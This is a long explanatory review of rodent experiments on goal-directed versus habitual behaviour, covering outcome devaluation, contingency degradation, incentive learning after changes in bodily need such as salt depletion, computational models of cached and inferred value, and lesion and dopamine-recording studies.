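Ratio and interval schedules usually differ in how often a press produces food and in how much food arrives per minute, so either difference could have explained the early failures. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues that ruled out both. In one comparison, the experimenters gave each ratio-trained rat the same probability of food per press as a partner on an interval schedule. In the other, they matched the food per minute. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats.

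Dickinson's explanation is that rats learn what an action produces by experiencing that more of it brings more food. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, then on a ratio schedule

Y = nB

where n is the chance that a press pays off. On an interval schedule, a widely used approximation is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. With n at 0.05, doubling the rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles the food from one pellet to two. With t at one minute and a at 1, the same extra effort raises the food from 0.95 pellets to 0.98. A rat on the interval schedule has little chance to discover that its rate of pressing matters.

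In Perez and Dickinson's model, the rat remembers how many times it pressed the lever and how many pellets it received in each of several recent stretches of time. The correlation between the two counts determines how strongly goal-directed control develops. Practice weakens the correlation because a practised rat presses at a steady rate, so the number of presses varies too little between stretches for the number of pellets to vary with it.

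### One lever or two

Giving rats a second lever can preserve goal-directed control even on interval schedules. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained one group of rats with two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution. A second group had a single lever for one of these foods and received the other at the same rate without having to press for it. The two-lever group pressed less after devaluation, even when tested with only one lever. The single-lever group pressed the same amount whichever food had lost its value.

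The correlation model explains this by how the rat moves between levers. In four one-minute stretches, a rat with two levers might press the grain lever 20, 0, 20 and 0 times, because it spends the second and fourth minutes at the sugar lever, and earn 1, 0, 2 and 0 grain pellets. The correlation between presses and pellets is then about 0.9. A rat with one lever might press it 21, 19, 21 and 19 times and earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 pellets, for a correlation of zero.

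Under the uncertainty model, the explanation is instead that the animal gets half as much practice on each lever. Drummond and Niv add in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that when two levers have nearly equal value, the animal might have to use its more accurate model-based system to tell them apart.

Experiments that varied the correlation directly have produced evidence against the correlation model. On interval schedules with frequent food, rats remained goal-directed whether the correlation they had experienced was strong or weak. With sparser food, their pressing appeared habitual in both cases. More training on the sparse schedules then made them goal-directed, whereas more training usually makes pressing habitual.

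In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) asked whether frequent food has the same effect when rats use two levers in turn. Only one lever was present at a time, and each earned a different food. All the rats had 15 training sessions, but the experimenters varied the average interval between available rewards. They also varied the total amount of food by changing how long each lever stayed in the box. They then made the rats averse to one of the two foods.

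| Experiment | Average interval on both levers | Rewards during training | Pressing fell after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 1,400 | No |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 1,400 | Yes |

Only the group whose rewards were both frequent and numerous was insensitive to devaluation. Neither condition was enough alone, and having two levers did not prevent the insensitivity. In a third experiment, both levers earned the same food, one at average intervals of 15 seconds and the other at 90. The 15-second lever delivered a third as much food in total, but devaluation reduced pressing on it more, and rats still pressed it more than the other lever afterward. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards strengthen both goal-directed and habitual control. This would fit the idea that the two kinds of control add together, and would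 mean that a large devaluation effect does not imply a weak habit.

### Giving the food for nothing

Hammond's contingency degradation procedure shows how free rewards remove the reason to press. Suppose that a one-second interval with a press brings water with probability 0.05 and one without a press brings nothing. Then

ΔP = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

A rat that presses in 40 of the 60 seconds in a minute gets 40 × 0.05 = 2 drops on average, and a rat that never presses gets none. Now let seconds without a press bring water with the same probability:

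ΔP = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

Hammond's rats pressed a lever steadily when pressing made water more likely, and their pressing fell sharply when water became just as likely without it. After that change, each rat had a 0.05 chance of a drop each second, so it averaged 60 × 0.05 = 3 drops a minute whether or not it pressed.

Free food might reduce pressing only because the rat is busy eating or full. To control for this, Balleine and Dickinson (1998), in *Goal-directed instrumental action*, trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then gave one of the foods free as well. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the free food. A general distraction should have reduced both actions, so the rats must have been sensitive to which action went with which food. This doesn't rule out that the rats tired of the free food in particular, which would amount to devaluation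 by satiety.

Rats can learn during a contingency degradation test but not during a devaluation test, so a rat with only cached values could fail the devaluation test and still adjust to degradation. Conversely, a rat might know that its food has become unpleasant and stop pressing at once, yet be slow to give up a belief about the lever that hundreds of earlier pairings support.

How often a rat presses also affects how much it can learn during degradation. With the probabilities above, a rat that presses in 10 seconds of every minute receives 2.5 free drops a minute, while one that presses in 55 seconds receives 0.25. The second rat has far less evidence that drops arrive without pressing. Well-practised animals often press fast, so some of their apparent insensitivity to degradation may come from having hardly tried waiting.

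In some experiments the two kinds of test give the same result. Manusky and colleagues found that mice trained for seven days ignored devaluation and also failed to adjust when pressing stopped producing rewards. But *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* argues that devaluation and degradation involve separable behavioural and neural mechanisms, and that each test involves several processes. It recommends measuring specific behaviours in the same animal at about the same time, rather than giving the animal a single label.

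### Presses as parts of a sequence

Dezfouli and colleagues think that a well-trained rat may no longer choose each press individually. In training with one lever, the rat follows a fixed pattern of pressing, checking the food magazine and pressing again. After enough repetition, it could store "enter the magazine, then press" as a single unit and choose that unit based on how much reward it has brought in the past.

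The food arrives in the middle of this unit. When the rat learns elsewhere that the food is bad, the unit's stored value does not change, because the rat no longer evaluates the steps inside it. The rat therefore makes a planning error and keeps pressing. On this account, insensitivity to devaluation is a side effect of faster planning, and explaining it does not require a separate habit system that learns cached values for single actions.

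Running a sequence without checking each step is risky because the second action may no longer suit the result of the first. Dezfouli and colleagues measure this risk by the average prediction error that the second action produces, and expect a sequence to form when this error is low. They tested 15 people on a two-stage gambling task to look for such sequences. People who had just won and repeated their first choice tended to repeat their second as well, even when chance had taken them to a different slot machine and they should have made a new choice.

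This account explains the effect of a second lever without appealing to correlations. If a rat sometimes presses the left lever after visiting the magazine and sometimes the right, no fixed sequence can form, and its presses should stay goal-directed. Cached-value theories can also explain the result by assuming that the animal expects the levers' values to keep changing. But Dezfouli and colleagues predict the same result in a completely stable environment, so an experiment with stable payoffs could help distinguish the explanations.

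They also tested a prediction about long extinction tests. Running a sequence of actions saves time, which is worth more when food is coming quickly. No food comes during extinction, so speed matters less, and the rat should go back to considering one action at a time.

The experiment used 20 rats that pressed a lever for sugar solution. After three days in which every press earned a reward, the rats had twelve sessions on interval schedules that lengthened from an average of 15 seconds to 60. By the end of these sessions, each rat had earned about 450 rewards. The experimenters then gave all the rats free sugar solution on three days, injecting half with lithium chloride and half with harmless saline. A ten-minute extinction test followed.

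In the first five minutes, the two groups pressed at almost the same rate (p = 0.91). In the last five, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others (p = 0.016), and the change between the two halves of the test was significant (p = 0.026). The rats evidently still had the knowledge to respond to the devaluation, but did not use it at first.

If the rats had relied only on cached values, the two groups' lever pressing should have declined together. But action sequences are not the only possible explanation for the difference. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the missing food might have changed the context or made the environment seem less stable, and that either could restore goal-directed control. The comparison rats also never became ill, a weakness that Adams and Dickinson had avoided. A general effect of illness could therefore have contributed to the difference, though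 it would probably have appeared in the first five minutes as well.

Short tests can also miss the late effect. If Dezfouli and colleagues had stopped after five minutes, they would have reported an ordinary habit. Iguchi and colleagues counted presses for three minutes, and *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* describes a five-minute test.

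### How habits depend on context and surprise

Moving a rat to a different chamber can have a similar effect. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats moderate training in one chamber, then extended training in another that looked, smelled and felt different. They devalued the food in both chambers, so the results could not be due to the aversion failing to carry over from one to the other. Devaluation reduced the rats' pressing in the first chamber but not in the second. In a related experiment, pressing was also goal-directed in a third chamber where the rats had never pressed.

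An unexpected event can restore goal-directed control in the original chamber. Bouton describes well-trained rats that had one session with a different kind of pellet. When the experimenters later devalued the original pellet, these rats pressed less, while rats without the surprise session did not. In another experiment, an unexpected half-hour meal just before the test also restored goal-directed control, even though the food was unrelated to pressing.

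This complicates devaluation by satiety, since feeding an animal just before the test might turn a habit back into a goal-directed action. Experimenters could then miss habits that a taste aversion would have revealed. The problem doesn't always arise, since Manusky and colleagues' mice kept pressing after a large drink of the flavour they had earned.

Surprise during training seems to prevent habits from forming. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, with no food on about half the tones. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings of a press with food, the rats were still goal-directed, although about 360 pairings can produce a habit when the lever is always available. The experimenters also compared rats that got food on every tone with rats that got food on half the tones, keeping the number of pairings equal, and only the rats with reliable food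 formed habits.

Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to an action once its result becomes predictable. The findings also count against the correlation model, because the rats pressed and ate only during the tone, which should have made the correlation between pressing and food high. But predictability did not matter when the signal was the lever sliding into the box. Rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* were sensitive to devaluation after one session with this signal and insensitive after six.

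Bouton concludes that the habit suppresses the older knowledge of what pressing produces but doesn't erase it, and that this happens mainly where the habit formed. This could partly fit the idea that the less uncertain controller determines behavior. If the critic treats each chamber as a separate situation, its cached values will be less certain in an unfamiliar chamber, and model-based evaluation should take over there. This idea doesn't as easily explain why an unrelated meal would have the same effect, and Bouton doubts that existing reinforcement learning models can explain the role of predictability.

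### Sudden changes in individual animals

Group averages can suggest that a habit strengthens gradually, as most theories of overtraining describe, even when no animal changes gradually. If ten rats each switch from goal-directed to habitual pressing overnight, but on ten different days, the group's average sensitivity to devaluation will decline in ten small steps.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University looked for the switch in individual mice. According to SciTechDaily's *Surprising New Study Challenges a Century-Old Theory of Habit Formation*, the mice always had acidic water at home, so they were never very thirsty. They could earn water they preferred by responding to a particular sound. At first they responded only some of the time. Then, from one trial to the next, each mouse began responding every time, although the procedure had not changed. Some mice later went back to responding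 selectively.

*Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (2023) reports that, in an experiment of this design, the switch came after thousands of trials. Afterwards the mice were insensitive to devaluation, and their pupils reacted less to errors. The finding may depend on keeping motivation low, since a very thirsty animal would respond to nearly every sound from the start, and no switch would be visible. The mice were also responding to sounds, so the finding may not apply to rats that can press a lever whenever they like.

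Researchers at Kyoto University produced habits in mice much faster by adding four days of specially designed training to an initial goal-directed stage. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Builds Habits* reports that the mice then differed widely in how often they performed the habit. These two studies, both reported in 2026, leave little doubt that rodents can become insensitive to devaluation. But they also suggest that the number of training trials is a poor guide to when a particular animal will do so. In some procedures, the change is reversible.

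### A stale value or no value

According to the abstract of a rat study on the Behaviorist Book Club site, researchers can confirm goal-directed control with devaluation and degradation tests, but they have no established criterion for positively detecting a habit. To detect one, they would have to rule out goal-directed control and also show that a stimulus triggers the response.

Even a positive result on that kind of test would not show whether the pressing comes from an outdated value for the press, an outdated value for a sequence of actions, or repetition alone, with no stored value involved.

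A follow-up experiment that lets the rat earn the devalued food again might not show whether it had been pressing because of an out-of-date cached value or a value-free habit. Earning the food should gradually lower a cached value but have no direct effect on a value-free habit. However, an unpleasant pellet from a familiar lever is also surprising, and Bouton's results suggest that surprise can return control to the goal-directed system, in which case the rat would stop pressing either way.

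## Experiments in which the animal's bodily need changes

An experimenter can change how much a food is worth to an animal by changing the animal's bodily need. A sweet drink is worth more to a thirsty rat than to one that has just drunk, and salt becomes valuable to a rat that is short of sodium. A rat that has never consumed the food in that condition has no memory of how good it would be. These experiments test how the agent obtains u(o), the outcome's present worth, which the formula for model-based evaluation, Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), takes as given. If the agent gets u(o) from memory, that value can go out of date just as a cached value can.

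### Tasting the food in the new state

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine ran the standard experiments on changes in bodily need. In one, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar solution and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although a thirsty animal should favour the drink.

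Other rats first had extra sessions in which they occasionally received sugar solution and pellets, with no lever or chain in the box. Some were hungry during these sessions and others were thirsty. In the final test, the rats that had been thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while those that had been hungry again showed no preference. The extra sessions could not have strengthened either action, because neither was available. The rats that had been thirsty in those sessions had learned that sugar solution is good when they are thirsty, which is incentive learning.

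Suppose the two foods are each worth 1 to a hungry rat, and the pellets are worth only 0.2 to a thirsty one. A thirsty rat that plans with the values it remembers from being hungry will value the lever and the chain equally. It correctly predicts what each action produces, but recalculating the value of each action would not help, because it would still be using the out-of-date value of the pellets.

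An acquired aversion can also have no effect on behavior until the animal tastes the food again. The lecture slides *Two Kinds of Motivational State* reproduce the design of a 1991 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, in which rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution and then became ill. Half became ill immediately after the sucrose, and the other half became ill too late to form an aversion. Half of each group then tasted the sucrose again before the extinction test, while the rest received water. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat would press less only if it had both become ill immediately after the sucrose and tasted it again afterwards, so the rats that became ill immediately but received water didn't act on their aversion.

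Adams and Dickinson had found a devaluation effect ten years earlier without deliberately having the rats taste the food again after it had made them ill. Their rats did so anyway, because the aversion took several pairings of food and illness to establish. From the second pairing onwards, each rat was tasting a food that had already made it ill.

Devaluation by satiety may itself provide incentive learning. Manusky and colleagues' mice could drink freely before the test, so they probably took the last of the flavoured drink when they were nearly full. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, note that animals learn what food is like when they are sated at the end of any long meal.

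Animals can also get this experience in ordinary life. Shipley and Colwill (1996) used a more dilute sugar solution and found that thirsty rats favoured it immediately. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. They suggested that weak sugar solution tastes much like water to a rat, and every laboratory rat has drunk water when thirsty. This makes it hard to be certain that an animal has never experienced an outcome in a given state.

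### A lever that predicted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found what looks like the opposite result. They fitted each of 12 rats with a thin tube that delivered liquid into its mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, with a sound, the rat received a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with its own sound, preceded a pleasant sucrose solution, and a third lever preceded nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sucrose lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

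One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, that together mimic a severe shortage of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it (p = 0.038) and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it (p = 0.008). They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sucrose lever and the third lever did not reliably change. Near the end of the salt lever presentations, over 80 per cent of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good.

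Salt did not follow the lever again until this point. The rats now reacted to the salt mostly as a pleasant taste, but the lever became no more attractive than it already was. The experimenters later checked the salt appetite separately by leaving a weaker salt solution in the home cage overnight. The rats drank 20.67 ml on average, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state.

Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats saw the levers alone again, and the salt lever had become partly repellent again. This is perhaps the most important result for a theory of stored values, because the rats' experience had been good when they last tasted the strong salt solution, so a value learned from the latest pairings should have stayed higher.

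"Instant" in the title refers to the first presentation of the lever, since a night passed between the injections and the test. Robinson and Berridge allow that the sucrose training may have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever can be attractive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rats remained as uninterested in the third lever as before.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes similar, earlier experiments by Fudim and by Rescorla and Freberg, in which rats first drank a bitter, sour or otherwise distinctive liquid mixed with salt. When the rats later became short of sodium, they sought out the flavour even with no salt in it, and before they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge started with a cue that strongly repelled their rats, so a mild existing liking for the cue could not explain why the rats later approached it.

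Rats might change how they approach the lever for reasons other than a change in its value. Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, had already looked for the change in the brain by recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the reward circuitry, while rats heard a sound that had previously come before salt. According to Dayan and Berridge, the neurons fired more when rats short of sodium heard the sound, but not in response to the shortage alone or to the sound when sodium was normal. The rats had not yet tasted salt while depleted. The sound filled the chamber and gave them nothing to approach, so the extra firing was unlikely to be a by-product of moving towards the cue.

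Robinson and Berridge found a similar pattern in 21 other rats by measuring Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. Fos rose most when depleted rats saw the salt lever, by 1,700 per cent over the normal level in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Depletion alone produced smaller increases in fewer places. Because the 21 rats were spread over four conditions, the exact percentages are not very reliable. Some evidence suggests that the pallidum also contributes to the behaviour as well as reflecting it. In *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking*, Chang, Smedley and colleagues (2017) used light to silence neurons there, and depleted rats became worse at looking for salt.

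### What a cue reveals about a critic

The salt lever is a Pavlovian cue, a signal that comes before an outcome regardless of what the animal does. Psychologists had been devaluing the outcomes of such cues since the 1970s. Holland and Straub (1979), for instance, taught rats that a noise came before food, then gave them an aversion to the food without playing the noise, and found that the rats responded less to the noise afterward. The rats had to combine what they had learned about the noise with what they had separately learned about the food, as Adams and Dickinson's rats later did with a lever.

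Responses to cues give more direct evidence about a critic than lever presses do, because a stale actor or a value-free habit can also keep a rat pressing. With a cue, there is no rewarded action for an actor to learn. The rat learns to predict what follows a situation, which is what V(s) represents. The salt rats had also never practised approaching the salt lever, so repetition could not have produced the approach.

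A temporal-difference critic would have handled the salt lever badly. Suppose that it values the lever at −1, that salt is now worth +1, and that the learning rate is 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the value of the lever after n tastes of salt in the new state is

V(lever) = 1 − 2(0.9)ⁿ

which stays negative until the seventh taste. In the extinction test the rats got no salt, so the critic would have been learning from outcomes worth 0. The lever's value would then be −(0.9)ⁿ, which creeps up towards 0 and never passes it. Such a critic could gradually lose its aversion to the lever during the test, but it could not find the lever attractive. Daw and colleagues' idea that the less certain controller gives way doesn't help here, because both the cache and the memories available to tree search contained only nasty salt.

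A critic in the rat's brain could have kept the old value of −1 while another process overrode it, so the rats' approach does not prove that the old value had gone. The partial return of the repulsion five days later fits this explanation as well as it fits a value worked out afresh each time. The pallidum recordings narrow the possibilities a little, since they show that at least one value-related signal changed before any relearning.

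Robinson and Berridge describe the change with the equation from the 2009 model paper, which adds a term for the body's state to what the animal has learned. In simplified form it is

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

where Ṽ(s) is the cue's momentary pull, r and γV(s′) are the learned part, and κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. When κ is 1 its logarithm is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If that value is −1, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 2.7. The idea that bodily state acts directly on cues is older than the equation. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger makes a food cue more compelling in the same way as it makes food taste better.

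If the same κ applied to every cue, however, it would also raise the third lever's value from 0 to more than 1, yet depleted rats still ignored that lever. So κ must apply only to salt cues, which requires the brain to record that the salt lever predicts saltiness in particular. A single number standing for "bad" does not contain that information.

### Predicting a taste instead of a value

Dayan and Berridge build their account on this point. They propose that a cue can also predict the identity of its outcome, meaning its taste and other sensory qualities, and that the body's current state then determines what that outcome is worth. On this account, the salt lever predicted saltiness throughout, and salt depletion made the predicted taste attractive instead of aversive. Researchers who modelled Pavlovian learning had mostly assumed that a cue only acquires a cached value.

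They call this model-based, although it is much simpler than planning. One version goes back to Pavlov, who thought that a cue comes to evoke some of the brain activity that the outcome itself would cause. If a lever evokes part of the brain's response to salt, it could become attractive when salt does, without the rat imagining a sequence of future events.

Evidence from a different procedure also favours the view that animals predict an outcome's identity. In blocking, a rat learns little about a tone added to a light that already predicts food, because the food is no surprise. Dayan and Berridge cite work by McDannald and colleagues (2011) in which blocking weakened when the experimenters switched to a different outcome of equal value. A critic that stores only value would have had no prediction error after the switch, so it would have learned nothing new about the tone.

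On this account, lever pressing does not change until the animal has tasted the outcome in its new state, because planning an action draws on remembered experience of how good the outcome was. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier reports in which rats in a new state of salt appetite failed to pursue actions that would get them salt. Incentive learning therefore applies to salt too. But if one part of the brain can compute that salt is now good, it is unclear why planning cannot use that result.

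The account must also explain why some cues do not adjust. Holland and Rescorla (1975) found that devaluing food promptly reduced responses to a cue that had come directly before the food, but had less effect on responses to a cue that had come only before that cue. In a 2004 experiment by Holland, well-trained rats put their heads into the food dish less often after devaluation, but a cue for the devalued food still made them work harder at the action that used to earn it. The cue's effect on that action was therefore out of date, even though its effect on food-dish entries had adjusted in the same rats.

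Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may blur the prediction, a process they call defocusing. The cue comes to predict "tasty food" instead of a particular pellet, so an aversion to the pellet doesn't affect the prediction. In their everyday example, the smell of cooking from an unseen kitchen can make a person hungry for a dish they can't identify. A change in general hunger could still affect a blurred prediction.

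Defocusing is a reasonable idea, but it makes the account hard to refute because it can explain either result. If a cue adjusts, its prediction was sharp, and if it doesn't, the prediction had blurred. At the extreme, a prediction of "something good" behaves almost exactly like a cached value. Dayan and Berridge recognize this problem and propose ways to tell the two apart. For example, a blurred prediction of food should make a rat work harder for other foods but not for a drug, whereas a cached value should make it work harder for either. Until somebody measures the blurring independently, defocusing describes the cues that don't adjust more than it explains them.

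### Distance from the outcome

In 2024, Steven Byrnes tried to explain both the salt result and the incentive learning result with one mechanism. In his model, innate circuits combine the critic's general score with specific predictions, such as an imminent salty taste, so behaviour can adjust to a new need in two ways. The critic, whose inputs include feelings such as thirst, may have learned from experience that this food is good in this state. Or the innate circuits may respond differently to the same specific predictions.

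Byrnes thinks that the salt rats adjusted in the second way. In his view, the lever triggered a prediction of salt, as it always had, and an innate rule that salt is good during a shortage gave that salt a positive value. The rule works even if the rat has never tasted salt while short of it. The thirsty rats at the sugar lever could have used a similar rule, but only if thinking about the lever triggered a prediction of drinking.

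He proposes that it did not, because specific predictions fade quickly with delay, distraction and intervening steps, while the critic's general prediction extends much further back from the outcome. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat pressing for sugar solution had to leave the lever, walk to the magazine, open a flap and drink.

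The best evidence for this comes from the flap covering the magazine. Balleine (1992) found that rats trained while hungry and tested while full, with no incentive learning in between, pressed the lever often but did not go into the magazine. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but entered the magazine often. Opening the flap is an action, like pressing the lever, yet it adjusted at once. The smell of food on the flap might explain this, but a more systematic experiment in 1995 again found that tasting the food in the new state mattered little for responses right next to the outcome and more for those further away. Balleine and colleagues' thirsty rats, which stopped performing the second of two actions sooner than the first, fit this pattern, as do Holland and Rescorla's results with cues.

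Dickinson illustrated the idea with an anecdote. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he still wanted watermelon and set off to find more. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put some of the fruit in his mouth.

An apparent exception is that rats will press a lever for salt more when they become short of sodium for the first time. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* cites such a finding as evidence that bodily state adjusts learned associations directly. But Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) showed that the extra pressing need not come from knowing what the lever does. In outline, their rats could get salt water through one door and plain water through another. For one group, the lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water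 door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the lever opened the plain-water door, and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the rats were short of sodium, with both doors shut and the lever disconnected, the two groups pressed equally. Both pressed more than they would have with normal sodium, and the increase was larger if they had tasted more salt during training.

Byrnes proposed, after the result was known, that being in the cage had become a cue for salt and raised the rats' motivation in general, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. The result matters for inferring values from behaviour because an action can become more frequent after a change of need even though the value of that particular action has not been corrected.

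Byrnes gives no figure for how quickly the specific predictions fade, so his account can't be used to predict whether five seconds or one extra step is too far. He also isn't certain of his reading of the salt experiment. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium at some point and eaten slightly salty feed, and a critic might have generalised from that to very salty water. He considers this less likely, but the result with the dilute sugar solution shows that such hidden experience can matter. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified the watermelon story. After Dickinson gagged, even a distant thought of watermelon would probably have made him feel sick, so at least some specific reactions in people can spread to remote thoughts.

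Byrnes's earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), treated the rats' nibbling of the lever as part of a foresighted plan to get salt. He later corrected this, pointing out that the lever never did anything, and has since marked the whole post as deprecated, saying that it contains "some kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions". With that correction, the experiment shows that how strongly a cue attracts a rat can change at once, but it leaves open whether a rat can plan a route to an outcome it has known only as unpleasant.

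Byrnes agrees with Dayan and Berridge more than their different terms suggest. He objects to calling an innate rule about salt "model-based", because the term then covers both wiring in the brainstem and a learned model of the world. But both accounts need a prediction of the specific outcome, separate from its value, and a bodily signal that acts on that prediction. Dayan and Berridge also accept that cues and actions further from the outcome may resist revaluation more. Byrnes differs from them mainly over whether it matters that the rat has to act.

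An experiment could separate these factors by squirting salt solution into the rat's mouth the moment it presses one lever and plain water when it presses another. If the closeness of the outcome is the deciding factor, rats short of sodium for the first time should immediately favour the salt lever. If actions depend on remembered worth even when the outcome is immediate, the rats should show no preference until they have tasted the salt in that state. The reverse test would put several seconds between a Pavlovian cue and the salt, to check whether the cue still changes from repellent to attractive.

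### Which changes take effect at once

| Change in the animal | Response tested | Adjusts before a taste in the new state? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of sodium | Approaching a cue that comes just before salt | Yes |
| Shortage of sodium | Pressing a lever that opened the way to salt water | Pressing rises, but no more than for a lever that gave plain water |
| Hunger to fullness, or the reverse | Entering the food magazine | Yes |
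| Hunger to fullness, or the reverse | Pressing the lever | No |
| Hunger to thirst | Pressing for strong sugar solution | No |
| Hunger to thirst | Pressing for dilute sugar solution | Yes, perhaps because it tastes like water |
| Illness after sucrose | Pressing for sucrose | No |

A change in need immediately alters an animal's response to a cue or its performance of an action if the cue or action comes just before the outcome and the animal has some innate or learned way of connecting that outcome with the need. The evidence for this is good in rats, and strongest for salt. Actions several steps before the outcome usually don't change until the animal has consumed the outcome in the new state. After that one experience, the animal can apply the outcome's new value to an action it has not performed since, which a cached value for the action would not allow.

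Distance from the outcome explains more of these results than the division between cues and actions does, though no experiment has varied the two independently with the same outcome and the same need. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* calls it the only food known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal according to bodily need, and a rat short of sodium has little time to learn by trial and error that salt would help. An animal whose need has no innate link to its remedy would have to rely on incentive learning, even when the outcome is nearby.

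## Lesions and recordings of value signals in the brain

When behaviour alone cannot show why a rat ignores devaluation, neuroscientists can damage or silence a brain region to find out which behaviour depends on it, or record its activity to find out what it responds to. Much of this work concerns the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain, and the dopamine neurons that connect to it. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017) explain in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* that brief bursts of dopamine activity resemble the prediction error δ that trains a critic.

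### Damage to the striatum and prefrontal cortex

In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation in instrumental learning*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) destroyed cells in the outer part of rats' dorsal (upper) striatum. The rats then learned to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, with enough practice for pressing to become habitual in intact rats. Lithium chloride gave some of the rats an aversion to sucrose. In the extinction test, intact rats pressed about equally with or without the aversion, but damaged rats pressed less if they had the aversion. The aversion had reduced sucrose drinking by similar amounts in damaged and intact rats, so a difference in its strength could not explain the result. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum behaved like intact rats.

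The inner striatum matters for goal-directed pressing. Yin, Ostlund and colleagues (2005), in *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, trained rats on two levers that earned different foods, which normally keeps rats sensitive to devaluation. Rats with damage towards the back of the inner striatum did not selectively reduce their pressing on the lever whose food had lost its value. They also failed to adjust to contingency degradation. Damage had much the same effect whether it came before or after training, as did temporarily silencing the region with a drug. The region therefore seems necessary both for learning what an action produces and for using that knowledge.

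*Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (Killcross and Coutureau, 2003) reports a similar split in the cortex. Each rat had short training on one response and much longer training on another. Intact rats were sensitive to devaluation after short training but not after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex ignored devaluation even after short training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex stayed sensitive even after long training.

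Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, because damage at one site removes goal-directed control but spares habits, and damage at another does the reverse. A general impairment, such as poor memory or low motivation, would not change behaviour in opposite directions depending on the site, so the results are good evidence that the two kinds of control depend on partly separate circuits. They also suggest that a habit covers up older knowledge without erasing it, as Bouton concluded from changes of context. In a separate experiment, Coutureau and Killcross silenced the infralimbic cortex of well-practised rats just before the test, and the rats' pressing became goal-directed again.

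A double dissociation does not show where the brain stores anything. Ostlund and Balleine (2005) damaged the prelimbic cortex after training and found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation, so that region seems to help rats learn what an action produces but isn't needed later to use that knowledge. A double dissociation also does not identify what a habit circuit stores. The outer striatum might hold cached values, an actor's response strengths, the strengths of value-free habits or whole sequences of actions. Removing any of these could leave a rat that presses only for food it wants, so the lesions don't show that the critic's values were out of date.

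### Dopamine responses to an inferred reward

A recording can show when a signal changes. The moment when an unexpected cue appears is convenient to measure, because the prediction error at that moment depends mostly on the cue. If the value of waiting for a cue is close to 0, then

δ = 0 + γV(cue) − V(waiting) ≈ γV(cue)

and the size of the dopamine burst should follow the critic's value for the cue. An experimenter can change the outcome's worth, present the cue once, and see whether the burst has changed before the animal could relearn anything.

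In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) recorded from 14 rats that could predict a reward only by inference. The rats first heard two pairs of sounds, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no reward. They then received flavoured milk during B and nothing during D. Finally, they heard A and C alone. They spent more time with their heads in the food cup during A than during C, although milk had never accompanied either sound.

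A standard temporal-difference critic would give A no value. When A led to B in the first stage, B was worth 0, so δ was 0 and V(A) stayed at 0. The milk later raised V(B), but V(A) changes only when A occurs, and nothing valuable followed A in the test. But 52 neurons that were probably dopaminergic, judging by how they responded to B and the milk, fired more to A than to C (p < 0.001). Neurons whose responses to B and D differed more also tended to differ more in their responses to A and C (r = 0.63). The same cells therefore seem to respond to both inferred and directly learned value.

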